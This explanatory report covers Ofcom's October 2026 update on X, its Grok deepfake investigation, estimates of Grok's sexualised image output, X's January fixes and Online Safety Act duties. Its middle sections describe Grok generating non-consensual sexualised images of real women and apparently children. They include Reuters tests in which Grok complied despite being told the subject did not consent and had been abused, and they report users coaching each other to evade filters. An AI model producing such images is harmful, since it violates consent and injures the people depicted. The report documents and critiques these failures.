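# Ofcom's October 2026 warning to X over illegal content, and the new restrictions on Grok

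## What Ofcom said about X and Grok in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published an update on its dealings with X, Elon Musk's social media platform (formerly Twitter). Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to reduce the risk of people in the UK coming across illegal content and of children coming across content harmful to them. The update covered X's handling of hate and terrorist posts, a formal investigation into sexualised fake images that people had made on X using the chatbot Grok, and restrictions on Grok's separate app. Ofcom did not decide whether X had broken the law, and its investigation was still open on 2 December.

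Ofcom began with hate and terrorist content, which gave most newspapers their headline. X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on how it handles UK users' reports of such content. In May it had promised to review user reports within set times, and Ofcom found that the new figures fell within those times and appeared to improve on evidence from earlier in the year. But Ofcom had "ongoing concerns" about how effectively X takes down illegal material, and it had heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping up its promised contact with outside experts. The time targets cover only how quickly X reviews a report, so a moderator can meet them and still wrongly leave a post up. X also supplied the timing figures itself, and Ofcom intends to check them against its own tests.

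Ofcom announced that its Grok investigation, open since 12 January, had reached the point of deciding whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. It set aside for now the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, because X had fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it will send X a provisional notice of contravention, which formally states its case, and X can respond before any final decision.

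The last part concerned a different company, SpaceXAI, which develops Grok and was called xAI until this summer. It had stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornographic images in the Grok app, and had stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom has no open investigation into SpaceXAI, but said it would monitor the restrictions and keep talking to the company about how the Act applies to the app.

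### Two common misreadings

Ofcom is worried about hate and terrorist content on X, but its formal assessment of whether X has breached the law is about Grok. The news coverage can give the impression that Ofcom is investigating X over hate speech and that Grok is incidental. The Reuters story, published by CNA as *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, mentioned both the concerns and the assessment in its opening sentence. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* put a line about an inquiry into Grok deepfakes directly under that headline.

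Ofcom's work on hate and terrorism began before it first contacted X about Grok in January 2026. It followed the attack on the Heaton Park synagogue in Manchester in October 2025, which killed two people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found posts on X celebrating the killings, and more than 30 MPs and peers then asked Ofcom to investigate the platform, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Investigation Into Major Social Media Platforms Over Illegal Hate Content*. Ofcom responded in December with what it called a compliance programme, a review of how the largest platforms handle reported hate and terrorist material, starting with one platform that it would not name. X's promises in May resulted from that programme.

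PoliticsHome and Nation.Cymru's *Ofcom probing how social media firms remove illegal hate and terror content* (2025) both called the December programme an "investigation", but Ofcom keeps that word for formal enforcement cases, which it announces publicly and which can end in a fine. The programme was confidential supervision. Ofcom describes this kind of work in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* as warning letters, meetings and other direct contact with a company, and gives the X commitments as an example. Supervision can turn into enforcement. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs at the outset that it would do so if the review turned up significant concerns, according to MLex's *Major social media platform under review in UK over terror, hate content* (2025). By the October update, Ofcom had announced no enforcement action against X over hate content.

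When Ofcom accepted X's commitments on 15 May, it told MLex that they had nothing to do with the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). The two still overlap, because both largely concern what X does once somebody reports illegal material. In the May announcement, Ofcom (2026) described the Grok investigation as examining X's duties on illegal content and its systems for dealing with it. A finding that those systems were poor would presumably be awkward for X on hate content too. But in its account of the investigation, Ofcom names only intimate images, child sexual abuse material and pornography, and does not mention hate or terrorism.

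SpaceXAI, not Ofcom, restricted Grok, after what Ofcom calls "engagement". Ofcom made no order, and it had said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app. It is hard to judge from outside how much credit the regulator deserves, because "following engagement" gives only Ofcom's account of the order of events. Ofcom did have some leverage on pornography, though. In its February update, Ofcom (2026) said it was considering an investigation into whether the company kept children away from pornographic material, so SpaceXAI had a reason to act before anyone forced it to.

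### Two companies and two versions of Grok

Ofcom is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), the legal provider of X. Ofcom's announcements usually call the company "X", but the case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), gives its full name.

SpaceXAI was previously called xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and Musk said in May that xAI would stop existing as a separate company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*. Documents from the first half of the year therefore use the name xAI, while later ones use SpaceXAI. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* noted that the purchase put X and Grok in the same corporate group as SpaceX's rockets and its satellite internet business, Starlink. Although X and Grok share an owner,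 the Act places its duties on the provider of each service, so XIUC is responsible for X and SpaceXAI for the Grok app.

Grok began as an ordinary chatbot, and X later built a version of it into the platform, which gave it a much larger audience, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains. There are thus two things called Grok in this story:

- The Grok account on X works inside the platform. Other users can see its replies, including any pictures. The January scandal was about this one.
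- Standalone Grok is the chatbot in its own app and website, where a person typically talks to it alone.

The same request can produce much the same picture from the Grok account on X and from standalone Grok, but the legal difference is large. Other users can see a picture that the Grok account posts on X, and X has duties about what its users encounter. A picture that standalone Grok makes for one person, without searching the internet, mostly falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the person can share it with other users of the chatbot.

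Other legal systems may draw the line elsewhere. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) counts three variants of Grok and argues that, under the Act, X should have covered Grok in its risk assessments, either as part of X's service or as a related system. The European Commission is running its own investigation and is not bound by Ofcom's reading of British law.

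### How the Online Safety Act works

Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* lists three kinds of internet service covered by the *Online Safety Act 2023*: user-to-user services, search services, and services whose provider publishes pornography. X is a user-to-user service, which section 3 of the Act defines as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A service with this function qualifies however little content its users share, even if they share none. The service must also have links with the UK. It has them if it has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. It also has them if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to think its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

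Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, "illegal content" means content that amounts to certain kinds of criminal offence, whether the crime lies in using the words or images, in possessing or viewing them, or in publishing them. X's duties on illegal content do not cover posts that are vile but lawful, so when people cite the amount of hatred on X as evidence against the company, only the criminal part is relevant.

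Priority illegal content is content that amounts to an offence on one of three lists in the Act, which cover terrorism, child sexual abuse and other serious crimes. Platforms must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and must remove it when they learn of it. Most of what Ofcom has raised with X falls under these lists. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that they include terrorist content and racially or religiously aggravated public order offences. Ofcom also treats child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without the subject's consent as priority content.

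X could not defend itself by saying that a machine made the pictures, because section 59 expressly allows for content from a bot to amount to an offence. For a platform like X, however, the section limits illegal content to material that counts as user-generated content on the service, so it matters a great deal which version of Grok produced an image.

Ofcom does not order X to delete particular posts. When it opened the Grok case, Ofcom (2026) wrote that it "is not a censor" and that platforms must decide for themselves whether a given item breaks UK law. It also cannot settle individual complaints, though Woodhouse notes that it can use them as evidence about a service. This is because section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires "proportionate systems and processes" designed to minimise the time priority illegal content stays up and to take down any illegal content swiftly once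 the provider knows about it. What is proportionate depends on the risks the provider has identified and on its size and capacity.

One terrorist video that stays up for a week does not prove a breach. Ofcom stressed in its reply to the MPs that the Act does not require platforms to eliminate illegal content entirely, according to PoliticsHome. Equally, X cannot clear itself by deleting the few images that reach the newspapers. Ofcom has to show how X handles illegal content in general, which takes large amounts of data, much of it held by X. This partly explains why an investigation that Ofcom called a matter of the highest priority in January had produced no provisional decision nine months later.

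### Timeline

- 3 December 2025: News outlets reported the start of Ofcom's compliance programme on hate and terrorist content.
- 5 January 2026: Ofcom contacted X about sexualised images from the Grok account and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline.
- 12 January: Ofcom opened its formal investigation into X. Three days later it welcomed measures that X said would stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people, but kept the case open.
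- 3 February: Ofcom explained that it was not investigating xAI "at this time". Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation, logs this as a ruling that xAI lay outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, which goes too far, since Ofcom was still weighing a case about age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day.
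- 17 February: Ofcom gave notice of a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would test X and the Grok account on X with accounts and devices under Ofcom's control.
- 15 May: Ofcom accepted X's commitments on hate and terrorist content.
- 14 October: Ofcom published the update on all three matters.
- 30 October: The High Court dismissed a challenge by X, Meta and TikTok to legally binding demands for moderation data that Ofcom had sent them in February. The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* does not link those demands to Grok. The judgment matters for Ofcom's other work all the same, because no court had examined this power before, as The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) points out.
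- Late November: Ofcom proposed that platforms should remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The proposal covers the whole industry, and the consultation runs until 20 January 2027.
- 2 December: The case page still showed the Grok investigation as open, with no change since 14 October.

Ofcom is due to publish its next analysis of X's record on hate and terrorism early in 2027, once it has more data. It said only that it aimed to publish an update on the Grok investigation "later this year", which as of early December left it a few weeks.

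X has said very little in public. It did not immediately respond to Reuters on 14 October, though the story went out the same day and X may have commented later. Its UK spokesperson had not answered the Associated Press about the May commitments either, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). X has responded to Ofcom: it answered the regulator's first questions on time in January and has since filed its quarterly report. But the public account of what X has done comes mostly from Ofcom.

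## How Grok produced sexualised images on X, and what X changed

### From a photograph to a public fake

By early January 2026, X users could get Grok to alter a picture in two ways, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). They could mention the Grok account in a post and type what they wanted, or use a new button that X showed on top of images in posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) says the editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

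In a typical case of abuse, a woman posted a photograph of herself, and another user replied asking Grok to remove her clothes or replace them with something more revealing. Grok generated an altered version, and the Grok account posted it as a reply, where she and anyone else reading the conversation could see it. The user didn't need her permission or any technical skill.

Replying to other people's posts was already the normal way to use Grok on X. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the European NGO AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions, so the figures cover general use of Grok and don't show how many photographs people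 misused.

Requests to undress people were increasing before the button appeared. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes them growing after August 2025, when xAI gave the separate Grok website a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, and escalating through December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Those totals include non-sexual images. The article ties the surge to Musk's post, but the editing feature was only two days old by then, and the totals cannot separate the two effects.

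Software for making fake nudes had existed for years, but X brought together a supply of photographs, an audience and the subject herself in the same conversation. Users also publicly coached each other on how to word requests and suggested further changes to pictures Grok had already made, according to a Guardian report on a sample of roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin.

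Conger and colleagues compare X with Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At the newspaper's estimated rate, the Grok account posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a single edited photograph.

### How many images Grok made

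The Grok account posted publicly, so outsiders could count its output. Three organisations published worldwide estimates based on large samples, but none of the estimates was specific to the UK.

| | Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
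| Classification | Google's Gemini model, with a manual check of 100 images | Two AI models, with a manual check of a selection | An AI tool, with some manual review |
| Share | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 65% were sexualised images of adults or children |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | About 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

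The two totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women, over a shorter period, and aimed for a conservative figure. A fourth count, by the independent researcher Genevieve Oh, gives a rough check on both. She analysed the account's output over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400. These rates are fairly close given how much the definitions vary, and only a very large error would bring the total below a million.

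The figure of 23,000 images of children calls for more caution because CCDH extrapolated it from 101 images in its sample, as a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. CCDH scaled that count up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over the period and got 23,338, so each image found in the sample represents about 231 in the estimate. Even if the sample was perfectly random and every image was classified correctly, chance would leave a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

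Judging age is probably a bigger source of error. Neither software nor a human reviewer can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered picture, and CCDH itself says the images "appear to depict children", according to a news agency report on LexisNexis. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the group had manually reviewed the sample, which should have removed the most obvious errors.

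Bouchaud's numbers for children are lower. About 2% of those 20,000 images, or around 400, showed somebody who looked 18 or younger. People often quote the 2% as the figure for sexualised images, but most of the 400 were not sexualised. A manual search of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young, which is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The gap does not show that either group made a mistake, because most of Bouchaud's period fell before the surge and the two groups used different definitions.

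None of these projects measured how many images were illegal. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. It would also include sexualised images that users requested of themselves.

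The British offence of sharing an intimate image depends on consent, which nobody can establish from the image alone. The Trinity College sample is better evidence because it consists of the requests themselves. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of them were for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. A sample of a few hundred posts is too small to give a precise share for the whole platform, but it makes it hard to argue that most of the material was consensual or showed invented people.

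Consent is irrelevant for images of children, and what matters is whether the image is indecent enough to be criminal. In January Ofcom referred cautiously to sexualised images of children that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material. Musk wrote on 14 January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Both his statement and CCDH's estimate could be right, because the estimate includes children in swimwear. But an image can be unlawful without full nudity, so his statement doesn't settle whether Grok produced illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, reported finding "criminal imagery" that people online said they had made with Grok, according to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*.

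Later accounts have tended to drop these distinctions. In December Vergnolle wrote of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, presenting a central estimate as a minimum and sexualised images as criminal ones. In the US, *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, placed both CCDH's 23,000 and the newspaper's 1.8 million in "nine days in December 2025", although CCDH had covered 11 days and most of both periods fell in January. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) refers to news reports of millions of "sexually explicit" deepfakes of identifiable people, but the estimates above do not establish that millions of images were sexually explicit or that millions showed identifiable people.

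On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH sample were still publicly available in posts on X, Holyrood reported. Even after X removed a post, the image still opened for anyone who had its direct address, according to Engadget. The count of 29 may be more useful to Ofcom than CCDH's larger figures because it is evidence of how well X removes illegal material. That evidence is incomplete, because the count does not show which of the 29 images had been reported to X.

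### What X changed in January

X's first response, on 3 January, was a warning from its safety team that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* pointed out that the statement did not apologise for Grok or announce any changes to it. Musk posted much the same warning that day.

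*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the Grok account had posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company's engineers were doing and should not count as an admission by X.

X introduced its first real restriction on 8 January, or 9 January in some accounts, three or four days after Ofcom had contacted the company. It limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Critics objected that X had turned the abuse into a premium feature, and AI Forensics found some support for this. Paying users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

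But the number of abusive images also fell sharply. On the morning of 9 January, NBC News found that the Grok account had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people. According to AI Forensics, fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January, down from about half at the end of December. A paywall alone would reduce the number of images without necessarily changing what they showed, so X had probably tightened its filters as well. *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 14 January that the account was refusing requests from both free and paying users to undress people.

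X confirmed a change later that day, which was already 15 January in Britain. Peters (2026), in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, reproduces the statement, which contained three measures:

- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all users, including subscribers.
- Only paying subscribers could create or edit any images through the account. X said this would help it hold abusers to account.
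- X would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, through the Grok account and "in Grok in X", in places where such images are illegal.

The last measure covers "Grok in X", which seems to mean the Grok tab, where users talk to the chatbot privately without leaving X. NBC News had found on 9 January that the tab still let users create, for free, sexualised images of people who had not consented. X announced restrictions on the tab only in certain countries, which it did not name. The UK was presumably among them, because a new British offence of creating non-consensual intimate images was about to take effect. When Ofcom welcomed the announcement, it mentioned only the Grok account, not the tab.

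Peters concluded in The Verge that X's claim was false, because its reporters could still make revealing images of a person that evening with a free account. But they used the Grok app, and X had promised nothing about the app. In much of the later argument over whether X kept its word, journalists likewise tested a different version of Grok from the one X described.

### What later tests found

Reuters ran the most detailed of these tests, published in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked the Grok chatbot to show the subject in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented a background for each request, telling Grok that the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit, and sometimes that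 the person was shy or had survived abuse.

In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In one exchange a reporter told Grok that a colleague had suffered abuse as a child and definitely did not consent. Grok produced the images anyway, and produced more after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

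In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced 29 sexualised images from 43 requests. The rate was 67%, down from 82% in the first round, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Across the tests, Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven replies. Other failed requests led to an error message, no reply or a picture of somebody else.

Reuters gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined to produce any images. This comparison is the strongest part of the exercise because it shows that other companies' safeguards could already stop such requests. The success rates are less informative. The reporters wrote the requests themselves, so the results cannot show how often ordinary users succeeded. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the tests do not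 show whether Grok would have made the most plainly illegal images.

The tests also provide little evidence about the Grok account on X, because Reuters tested the chatbot. Reuters reported that the public account was producing fewer sexualised images than before. Ofcom said in October that the standalone service had begun blocking revealing images of real people at about the time the investigation opened. Reuters did not report the UK reporters' results separately, so its figures cannot show how well any such block worked in Britain.

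A male reporter for The Verge later tested Grok with photographs of himself, using the chatbot interface on X as well as the app and the website. He found that Grok would still undress men in all three, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. One reporter's pictures are weak evidence, but they suggest that xAI had designed some of its filters around the publicised cases involving women.

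The evidence suggests that the public account improved greatly and lastingly, though it still produced some sexualised images. On 22 January Conger and colleagues wrote that it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in other close-fitting clothes. In April NBC News searched a month of posts on X and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women, many of them singers or actors. Grok had made them for users trying to get past the January restrictions. None showed nudity, and none of the women appeared to be minors. The account was refusing or ignoring many other requests.

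Dozens in a month is a tiny fraction of what the account had been posting every hour in early January. The count is a minimum, because X is difficult to search thoroughly and NBC News could not see what people made in private. Its reporters said the examples were not hard to find, so it is unclear why X had not found them first. Most had disappeared by the day after NBC News contacted xAI, some replaced by notices that the post had broken X's rules.

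### How X has explained itself

X has never published a full account of what went wrong. It first blamed users, and Musk did so again on 14 January. Peters reported that he attributed the remaining problems to "user requests" and occasional "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" to detailed questions about the Reuters tests.

X gave more detail in April, after the NBC News report. It said that it strictly prohibited using its tools to undress real people, and that xAI monitored public use, filtered prompts, updated its models often and analysed attempts at evasion as they happened. X did not say when it had introduced these safeguards or how often they failed. In March, in a Dutch court case over the deepfakes, xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. The court ordered that Grok be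 stopped from generating images that undress people.

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The commissioner also judged the safeguards then in place insufficient under Canadian privacy law and recommended that X suspend Grok until it had better ones (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). The companies rejected the findings, saying they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do with Grok. The commissioner cannot force them to comply.

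AI Forensics found that in early January users did not need to get around any safeguards to produce sexualised images, because simple requests worked. Once X decided to act, it cut the share of such images from about half to less than a tenth within two weeks. The argument that no company can prevent all misuse is reasonable and fits the images NBC News found in April fairly well, but it does not fit what happened in early January.

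## The legal duties X is being tested against

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom has to decide whether X assessed the risks properly, took proportionate steps to keep illegal images away from people in the UK, and dealt quickly with the ones it knew about. The Act does not require X to prevent every misuse of an image generator, and X may be right that no company can.

The duties still in scope are in sections 9, 10, 20, 21 and 22 of the Act. Ofcom's case page also lists the duties to protect children, which Ofcom set aside in October. The duty to assess the risk of illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, and the other duties on illegal content took effect a day later. X had about nine months to comply before Grok's editing feature appeared at the end of December.

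### Which images are illegal

Sharing an intimate image of somebody without their consent was already a crime in January. In England and Wales the offence is in section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It applies to a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state, so it covers fakes. The sharer commits the offence if the subject does not consent and the sharer has no reasonable grounds to believe that they do. Threatening to share such an image is also an offence.

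When Ofcom opened the case, it cited section 66D of the same law for the definition of an "intimate state". This includes sexual acts, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are exposed or covered only by underwear. A realistic fake nude clearly qualifies. Whether a picture of the same woman in a bikini qualifies is harder to decide, and may depend on how revealing the bikini is and whether the picture as a whole is sexual. Many of the images researchers counted in January were of this second kind.

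The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, brings together the existing definitions of illegal images of children. They cover indecent photographs, indecent "pseudo-photographs" (computer-made images that look like photographs), and certain other prohibited images such as drawings. Making, possessing and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) were all illegal before this year, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) points out. A user who privately asked Grok for such an image in January could therefore have committed a crime even if nobody else saw it.

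On 6 February, a month after the scandal, it became an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. A justice minister had signed the regulations that brought the offence into force, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, on 15 January. Prosecutors can bring a case up to three years after the offence, but must do so within six months of having enough evidence.

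The date matters less for X because the Grok account posted its pictures publicly, and the older offence of sharing could already apply to them. The new offences extend the law to images that a user makes and keeps, which are mostly a problem with standalone Grok.

Sharing intimate images and the main CSAM offences were already priority offences in January. In June, Osborne Clarke said the creating and requesting offences were still to be added to the priority list.

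### The risk assessment

Suppose a woman in Leeds posts a holiday photo on X in the first week of January 2026. A stranger replies asking Grok to remove her clothes, and the Grok account posts a realistic fake nude in the conversation. She reports it, and a moderator reviews her report.

X's duties to her began before she posted anything. Under section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, X needed a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. It had to keep this up to date, and it had to carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to the design or operation of its service. The assessment has to cover, among other things:

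- how likely users are to encounter each kind of priority illegal content, with a separate assessment for each kind
- how likely people are to use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence
- which functions of the service increase these risks, and how easily, quickly and widely content can spread
- how severe the resulting harm could be
- how the company's business model, governance and safety technology raise or lower the risk

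X could not give "sexual content" a single risk rating, because intimate image abuse and CSAM need to be assessed separately. It also had to consider how its own features affect the risk. A button that lets a stranger alter a woman's photograph, connected to an account that publishes the result where her followers can see it, fairly obviously raises that risk.

Section 9 does not define "suitable and sufficient", a phrase that British health and safety law also uses for an employer's assessment of dangers at work. An assessment could fail because X left out something on the list above, or because X covered it but reached a conclusion that the evidence did not support. A wrong forecast is not automatically a breach. But X would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen people using Grok to undress others, since such requests had been growing since August 2025.

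Parliament did not define "significant change" in section 9 either, and Ofcom has not said which changes it is looking at. The most likely one is the editing feature of 29 December. X could argue that users were already asking Grok for such pictures by mentioning its account, and that the button only made this quicker. This argument seems weak, because a company has to consider how easily illegal content can spread. Read literally, the duty would also apply to the restrictions X introduced in January, or at least the larger ones, although it would be odd for Ofcom to penalise a company for rushing out a safety fix.

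The timing should be the easiest part of the case to establish. A company must carry out the further assessment before it makes the change, so an assessment that X completed in mid-January could not excuse a launch in December. Section 23 requires companies to keep a written record of every assessment, including how they carried it out. Ofcom's case page does not list section 23 among the duties under investigation, but the record should exist, and Ofcom can demand it.

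Ofcom has not published X's UK assessment or disclosed whether X prepared a new one for the editing feature. The nearest public evidence comes from the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report each year on the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the risk under control, and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

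This makes it more likely that X also left Grok out of its UK assessment. Both assessments concern the same platform, and a company that treats Grok as a separate product for one regulator will probably do the same for another.

Vergnolle's finding gives outsiders good reason to suspect that X's British assessment has the same omission, but does not prove it. The EU reports cover broad "systemic" risks, whereas the British assessment must address intimate image abuse and CSAM separately, so X may have had to consider features that it could leave out of the EU reports. X could also have written a separate assessment of the editing feature for the UK alone. And if X finished its latest EU report before the feature launched on 29 December, the omission is not evidence of how it handled the launch, although Grok was already generating images on X by then. Ofcom can read the British assessment,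 so it does not need to infer the contents.

### Preventing and removing the image

Section 10 requires X to use "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, and to manage the risks of crime on its service and harm to individuals. Where proportionate, these measures must cover the design of features, terms of use, staffing and moderation. X therefore cannot treat the matter solely as one of punishing users afterwards, as it did in its first statement on 3 January.

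For the woman in Leeds, prevention means stopping Grok from posting the fake at all. X could have made the chatbot refuse requests to undress people, barred users from editing strangers' photographs, or checked each picture before Grok's account posted it. X had to take only those measures that were proportionate, given its size and capacity and the findings of its latest risk assessment.

The link to the risk assessment gives companies an incentive to overlook dangers, since they have less to mitigate, at least on paper, if they identify fewer risks. Section 9 guards against this, because an assessment that overlooks an obvious danger is itself a breach. Ofcom may well need to decide whether X's assessment was adequate before it can decide what measures were proportionate.

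X cannot plausibly claim to lack capacity. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Even if that is right, a small team doesn't show that the business couldn't afford a larger one. The team was Grok's rather than X's, but X chose to put Grok on its platform, and X's duties cover the platform's design.

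The evidence on feasibility also weakens X's case. Rival chatbots refused the requests that Reuters tried on them, and X itself had sharply reduced the share of revealing images by mid-January. It is hard to see why measures that were practical on 14 January were disproportionate on 29 December. X's best reply is probably that it did not know how people would use the feature, but that raises the question of whether its risk assessment should have anticipated this use.

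X must design its systems to minimise how long the fake stays up, and to take it down swiftly when somebody reports it or X otherwise learns of it. In January the Act set no deadline in hours. X would struggle to show that it had taken the woman's picture down if it deleted the post but left the image accessible at its direct URL, as it did with some of the January images.

Section 10 does not settle whether X "becomes aware" of a picture when its own chatbot posts it. On an ordinary platform, a user uploads the image and the company may not know it exists, but X's own account published this one. Ofcom may prefer to avoid the question. By the first days of January, X certainly knew about the problem in general, even if no employee had seen this particular picture.

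X may have a defence in Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways of complying with the Act. A company that follows the relevant measures in a code counts as complying with the matching duty. It may use other measures instead, but must keep a record explaining how they meet the duty. The measures Ofcom gave as examples in January included easy reporting, properly resourced and trained moderators, and systems for swift removal, but none was about a platform's own image generator. If X could show that it followed every measure that applied to it, Ofcom would find it harder to establish a breach of section 10.

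But following the codes protects companies only on certain duties, and the risk assessment duty is not one of them. This is another reason to think X is most exposed under section 9. Nobody outside Ofcom and X knows whether X followed the codes.

### Reports, complaints and free expression

Under section 20, X must make it easy for users and other "affected persons" in the UK to report content they consider illegal. A woman in Leeds should therefore be able to report a faked image of herself even if she has no account and somebody else posted her photograph. The parent of a child in an image has the same right, as does an adult helping another adult to use the service.

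Section 21 requires X to have a transparent, easy-to-use complaints procedure that leads to "appropriate action", though X does not have to agree with every complaint. The moderator in the example has to judge whether the picture is illegal, and consent is the difficult part. The test under section 192 of the Act is whether X has reasonable grounds to infer that the content is illegal, which is a lower standard than criminal proof. A fake nude, a stranger's public request to undress the woman and a report from her would together normally be enough.

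She can complain that X is failing in its duties under section 10 if the moderator still leaves the picture up. The stranger can also complain that X made a mistake if it removes content he posted, or suspends him over it, because it considers the content illegal. Without this second right, the safest course for a platform would be to delete everything anyone reported.

Section 22 addresses the same danger more generally by requiring X, when it designs its safety measures, to have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression within the law and to protecting them from breaches of privacy law. *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, argues that companies must therefore do the kind of balancing that public authorities do under the Human Rights Act, and that this was always going to be difficult.

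The Leeds case is easy, because a fake nude of a private person has next to no value as expression. X would have a stronger free-expression objection to a blanket ban on editing pictures of real people, which would also prohibit satire and harmless jokes. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, was lawful.

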